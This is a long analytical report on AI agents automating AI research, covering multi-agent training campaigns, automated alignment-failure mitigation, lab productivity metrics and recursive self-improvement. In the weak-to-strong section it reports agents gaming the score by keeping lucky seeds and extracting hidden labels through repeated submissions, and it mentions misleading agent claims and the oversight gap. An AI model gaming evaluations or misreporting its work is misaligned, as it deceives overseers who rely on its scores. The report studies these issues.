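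Teams did worse when one agent assigned the work to the others. That result comes from a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

### Four agents train one model

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, tested sharing on a much larger job. PostTrainBench lets an agent train a separate model for each exam, but here four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into one model that was good at six kinds of task. Each agent worked in a sandbox with eight GPUs for 104 hours. The agents could see their scores on one set of tests but didn't know that a second set existed. These are the results on the hidden tests:

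| Ability | Base model | Agents' model | Official instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
| Programming | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The two trained models score about the same on average, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.0 to +2.6 points. The table uses longer answer limits that Zhou, Wang and colleagues added after the campaign. Under the original limits, the agents' model scored 46.7 and the official one 48.0, a difference also too small to tell them apart. The similar averages hide a large weakness in logic and mathematics. The developer's own reasoning version of the model scored 63.0.

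The agents began by fine-tuning the base model on public examples of step-by-step reasoning. Agent 3 then found that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as it had to on most of the tests. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this, because the model chose words with some randomness during training and so rarely got stuck. Agent 3 had the model generate a quarter of its training answers without randomness. Its model's score on the visible tests rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and within six hours the other three agents were using the same change.

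Next came weight merging. Models that start from the same base have matching parameters, so an agent can average two models parameter by parameter. The agents also moved the merged model further away from the base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + f\,(\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.1 in the base model, and 0.2 and 0.4 in two agents' models. The average is 0.3, and with *f* = 1.2 the new value is 0.34. Agent 3 used values of *f* between 1.2 and 1.3, which improved logic but somewhat reduced knowledge.

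The last stage was self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own best answers. The merged model answered each training problem four times, and the agents trained it on the shortest answer to each problem that a program marked as correct. Two agents did this separately, and the team submitted an average of their models. Among the models that led to the submission, the best score on the visible tests was 49.7 after fine-tuning, 61.7 after reinforcement learning, 65.5 after merging and 66.1 after self-distillation.

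People supplied the goal, the tests, the GPUs, a pool of cleaned public data, and starter code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging, but gave no research advice. Stronger models had written much of the public data. A message from the operator also led the agents to start sharing models. For almost 16 hours they had sometimes read each other's files but exchanged no notes or models. Then the operator told them the result would be the team's submission, and 56 seconds later an agent fetched a teammate's model.

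Zhou, Wang and colleagues didn't compare the team with one agent using the same total computing power, or with four agents working without sharing, so we can't tell from the campaign how much the teamwork added. The rise from 61.7 to 65.5 came from merging different agents' models, but one agent could also train several models and merge them. The single-agent comparison looks feasible because each agent was active only about 9% of the time and mostly waited for the GPUs, so one agent could perhaps have kept all 32 GPUs busy.

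Four copies of one model may also add little variety. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public dataset as their main source. Two later attempts to start again from other data scored lower, and the agents dropped them.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Copies of a model also settled on the same ideas in an earlier project, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This resembles the problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

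The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. After 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. However, the researchers were tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones, so the two figures don't compare people and agents on the same task.

The 0.97 is probably too high as well. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever random seed happened to score best. Some also worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The best method carried over to other data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to Import AI (2026). But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small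 to distinguish from noise.

In one team, each agent began with a different, loosely worded research direction. This team improved faster and finished higher than a team without assigned directions, whose agents soon converged on a few approaches. There was only one team of each kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar system to ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each behavior, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The score combined three to five safety benchmarks with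 a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, according to the appendix to the web version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Each drop could be noise by itself, but drops in all ten cases probably aren't. The capability check could also miss a drop of about 11 points, so the appendix supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's summary, which says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities.

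For a human comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%.

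Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, so much of their advantage probably came from feedback. The scoring rule also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For each failure, the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas. A fairer test would give researchers the same evaluator and number of hours, then score both sides on new benchmarks.

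The researchers also tested whether sharing helped by running the system without the forum. The score on one failure fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each figure comes from a single run. The complete system scored 29.4% in a separate comparison on the same failure, so chance might account for the six-point drop. Unlike in Wen and colleagues' project, giving the five agents different starting ideas didn't help. Those ideas were specific proposals from human researchers, and Wen and colleagues had noticed during development that specific ideas worked worse than loose directions.

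### Do cooperation scores predict research results?

No published study seems to have tested the same agents both on a cooperation benchmark and as a research team, so any link between cooperation scores and research performance is a guess based on indirect evidence.

The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026), which compared agents that share a workspace with the same number of independent agents. One task was to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that shared their work got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 bytes for the best known human solution. So models can gain from working together on research, even though most models in the maze tests had a collaboration gap.

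Sharing didn't always help. Independent agents did better than teams when budgets were small, and sharing brought no advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents may have no reliable way to rank unfinished solutions. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents.

A shared verifier can replace much of the negotiation that cooperation benchmarks test. If an agent posts a false claim, a teammate can run the code and see the score. If two models merge badly, the team discards the result and loses only some time. No agent has to keep a promise about particular lines of code. Agents that do badly on CooperBench could therefore still make a good research team when they share a verifier. The necessary conditions are fairly common. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) found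 that 85 of 139 public software projects related to AI research agents compare candidates by a single number. But a verifier can miss other effects of teamwork. In an Anthropic study, teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents, and a score for effectiveness alone would show only the improvement.

Cooperation scores should matter more when agents split a single task. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents had to combine their changes into one plan without collisions. Checking which combination of changes worked best cut the team's search time by about 30%, while merging every change unchecked didn't help. Agents that share a codebase have the same problem, and their tests may not catch every conflict.

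Even then, a cooperation score from one setting may be a poor guide to another. On *CoMemBench* (2026), which tests whether agents pass on the information their teammates need, the ranking of team designs changed with the subject and with the model behind the agents. The research teams also had a different problem from the teams on CooperBench, as copies of one model kept choosing the same idea. A kitchen test that measures how well copies spread out across tasks might predict research results better than a test of whether they keep their promises.

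Researchers could test whether the collaboration gap on CooperBench correlates with the gain from sharing on research tasks by measuring both for ten or more models, with equal spending for teams and independent agents. They would also have to control for how well each model does alone, since a strong model may do well on both. With only ten models, the correlation would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so detecting a weaker one would need a larger study.

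## Comparing benchmark scores with laboratories' own records

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) gave the model five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own AI research. Getting from scores on such tasks to automated research takes four assumptions:

| Assumption | Published evidence that bears on it |
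|---|---|
| The tasks represent the work that AI researchers do | lists of research tasks, and OpenAI's success rates by kind of work |
| Success on tasks of a few hours carries over to longer projects | OpenAI's success rates by length of task |
| The work left to people doesn't hold up the rest | METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving |
| People can use the results without checking all of them | OpenAI's count of tasks that needed human help |

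A high benchmark score doesn't show how much an agent would speed up a laboratory's research, because even an agent that writes perfect code could barely help if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. That makes the laboratories' own records more important, but those records may be biased because the laboratories collect them about their own products.

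### The parts of research that benchmarks leave out

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks in six categories. It is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. The last column compares the categories with the main research benchmarks.

| Category | What it includes | Coverage by benchmarks |
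|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | very little, because the developer usually picks the question |
| Design | research ideas and engineering plans | some, as on MLR-Bench |
| Build | code and datasets | the most |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | mainly short training runs |
| Analyze | experiments, models, use after release | some, as on FIRE-Bench |
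| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | mainly finished papers |

Even within a category, a benchmark task can be much easier than the real work. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. The list is also limited because it describes how people work now. AI systems doing research might not need to write each other memos, for instance.

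In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize benchmarks for focusing on software engineering and neglecting how researchers generate and prioritize ideas. They want companies to track how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labor. The time records would be especially useful. If agents took over the coding but researchers spent the saved hours reviewing it, a benchmark would show a large gain in ability while the laboratory gained little.

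### OpenAI's success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

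Benchmarks test coding more than anything else, so the 25% figure is a reason not to assume that high scores carry over to a company's own software. But researchers may give agents harder tasks in coding than in monitoring, which would explain part of the difference.

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report in September. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which can matter a lot. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the two reports' figures may not be directly comparable.

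The rates also cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that this choice may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For example, if agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and easy tasks grow from a fifth of the total to half, the overall rate rises from 28% to 40% without any improvement in the agents. The rate can also understate improvement, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. The 46% figure is therefore a share of delegated tasks, not of all research. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories in September, high-level planning made up a minimal share.

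### From hours to months

OpenAI's two sets of figures give a rough idea of how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If a four-to-eight-hour task were simply two shorter tasks in a row, and the agent had to succeed at each independently, the October rate for the longer tasks would be

$$0.46 \times 0.46 \approx 0.21$$

The reported rate is 35%. In March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the reported rate is 13%. Agents therefore do better on longer tasks than this simple model predicts. This may be because they notice and fix some of their own mistakes, but researchers may also pick their long tasks more carefully. Neither figure is much evidence of how agents would do on a project of several months.

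In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google's agents is about nine minutes. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

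Part of this gap was predictable. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the exact subject may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities is therefore fairly strong, but the 16-minute figure understates them because it depends on the 80% threshold. At a threshold near 50%, OpenAI's unadjusted figures give a task length of hours.

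### When delegating saves time

The right threshold depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. With success rate *p*, checking time *c* and working time *T*, the researcher spends an average of

$$c + (1 - p)\,T$$

hours. At March's 23%, that is 3.3 hours, so delegating wastes time. At October's 46%, it is 2.6 hours, a saving of about 13%. If checking took only 15 minutes, the saving in October would be about 38%. Agents can therefore be useful for tasks they fail more often than not, but only if people can check the results quickly.

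The calculation also assumes that the researcher catches every failure. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents still need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to fix. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Neither finding shows how many errors people miss. In InnovationEval, people found the misleading claims only by examining the runs afterward.

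Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents could widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than anyone can review, or narrow it, because they leave more detailed records than people do and other AI systems can help read those records. To find out which is happening, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies look back at how well their oversight worked. They expect this to take more effort than most of their other proposals, but it would also provide the most direct evidence on whether people can safely skip some of the checking.

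### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Work counts as led if it reaches level 4 on an automation scale, a level that still involves human supervision. Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale uses the same name for level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At level 5, the AI needs little or no human involvement.

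An index with a cutoff can rise much faster than the ability it measures. If a quarter of tasks moved from level 3 to level 4, the share of work counted as AI-led could jump from 0% to 25%, while the average level would rise by only 0.25. People would have gone from closely directing those tasks to supervising them, which is a real change but a smaller one than readers might infer from the index.

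Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. A Claude model may rate another Claude model's work too highly, just as one MLR-Bench judge may have favored experiments run by a copy of itself. The company could test for this by having its researchers and a competitor's model rate a sample of the same tasks, with the month of each task hidden. In a November statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would release another report on the speed of its progress.

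### An outside look at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the findings. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

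In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, of about 12 times their normal productivity with the latest model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as each of its employees.

METR's estimate is better evidence than the polls or Anthropic's index because it measures how fast the models improved. But its main measure is an index of benchmark scores, which METR acknowledges covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real progress. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later pace look faster. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.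 The two findings may be compatible, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and smaller experiments.

Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

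### Is judgment the limit?

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) provides some of the best support for the view that agents can speed up research without good judgment. Its eight interviewees described forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as much slower. Six thought that AI able to pass engineering evaluations would automate a substantial part of their working hours. One estimated 60%, which would make that researcher at most 2.5 times as fast. Another expected to save only hours or days on a project of several months.

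More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what this implies for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each unit of other work needs a fixed amount of code, then making coding instant would let the researcher do twice as much other work. That would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase must then mean that code can partly replace other work, or that much of the new code is worth little.

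Kwa considers it plausible that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. The analysis on METR's site (2026) also lists reasons for doubt. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may now build minor tools worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code.

The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues, based on the two shadow evaluations, that agents mainly lack judgment. OpenAI's researchers mostly agree that people still have the better ideas. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, and one said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are recollections from people judging their own contributions. One researcher had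 no confidence that the human advantage would last.

The two sides disagree partly about whether many cheap experiments can make up for poor choices. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 20 of an agent's. The researcher has time to test two ideas and the agent can test ten. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 36\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

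The agent does slightly better despite its worse judgment, provided that a verifier can recognize a success. But when each test needs an expensive training run, nobody can afford the other eight tests, and judgment matters much more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark, so humans may not keep their advantage in this kind of judgment.

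METR's findings suggest that a laboratory's work can speed up well before this question is settled. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, yet the pace of improvement has roughly doubled.

### Whether progress feeds itself

A faster pace doesn't mean that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Better models speed up research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If one improvement takes time *T*<sub>n</sub>, makes research *g* times as fast, and leaves the next equally large improvement needing *h* times as much work, then

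$$T_{n+1} = \frac{h}{g}\,T_n$$

The loop accelerates on its own only if *g* is greater than *h*. Suppose an improvement took 12 months and made research 1.5 times as fast. If the next one needs 1.2 times as much work, it will take 9.6 months. If it needs twice as much, it will take 16 months, and the company will need more people or computers to keep its old pace.

METR's estimate provides some evidence about *g* but very little about *h*. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Even if progress continues, the loop could still depend on growing budgets.

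In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses what he calls a naive extrapolation from the same findings to suggest that AI systems could be fully improving themselves in less than a year. He quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR is more cautious. It considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that their catastrophic risk was low.

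Crossing a threshold for speed does not by itself show that *g* exceeds *h*. To estimate *g* and *h*, a company could give similar teams the same computing budget, let some use the newest model and others an older one, and compare how long they take to reach the same improvement. Repeating this with each new generation of models, at the same budget, would show whether equally large improvements were taking more or less time.
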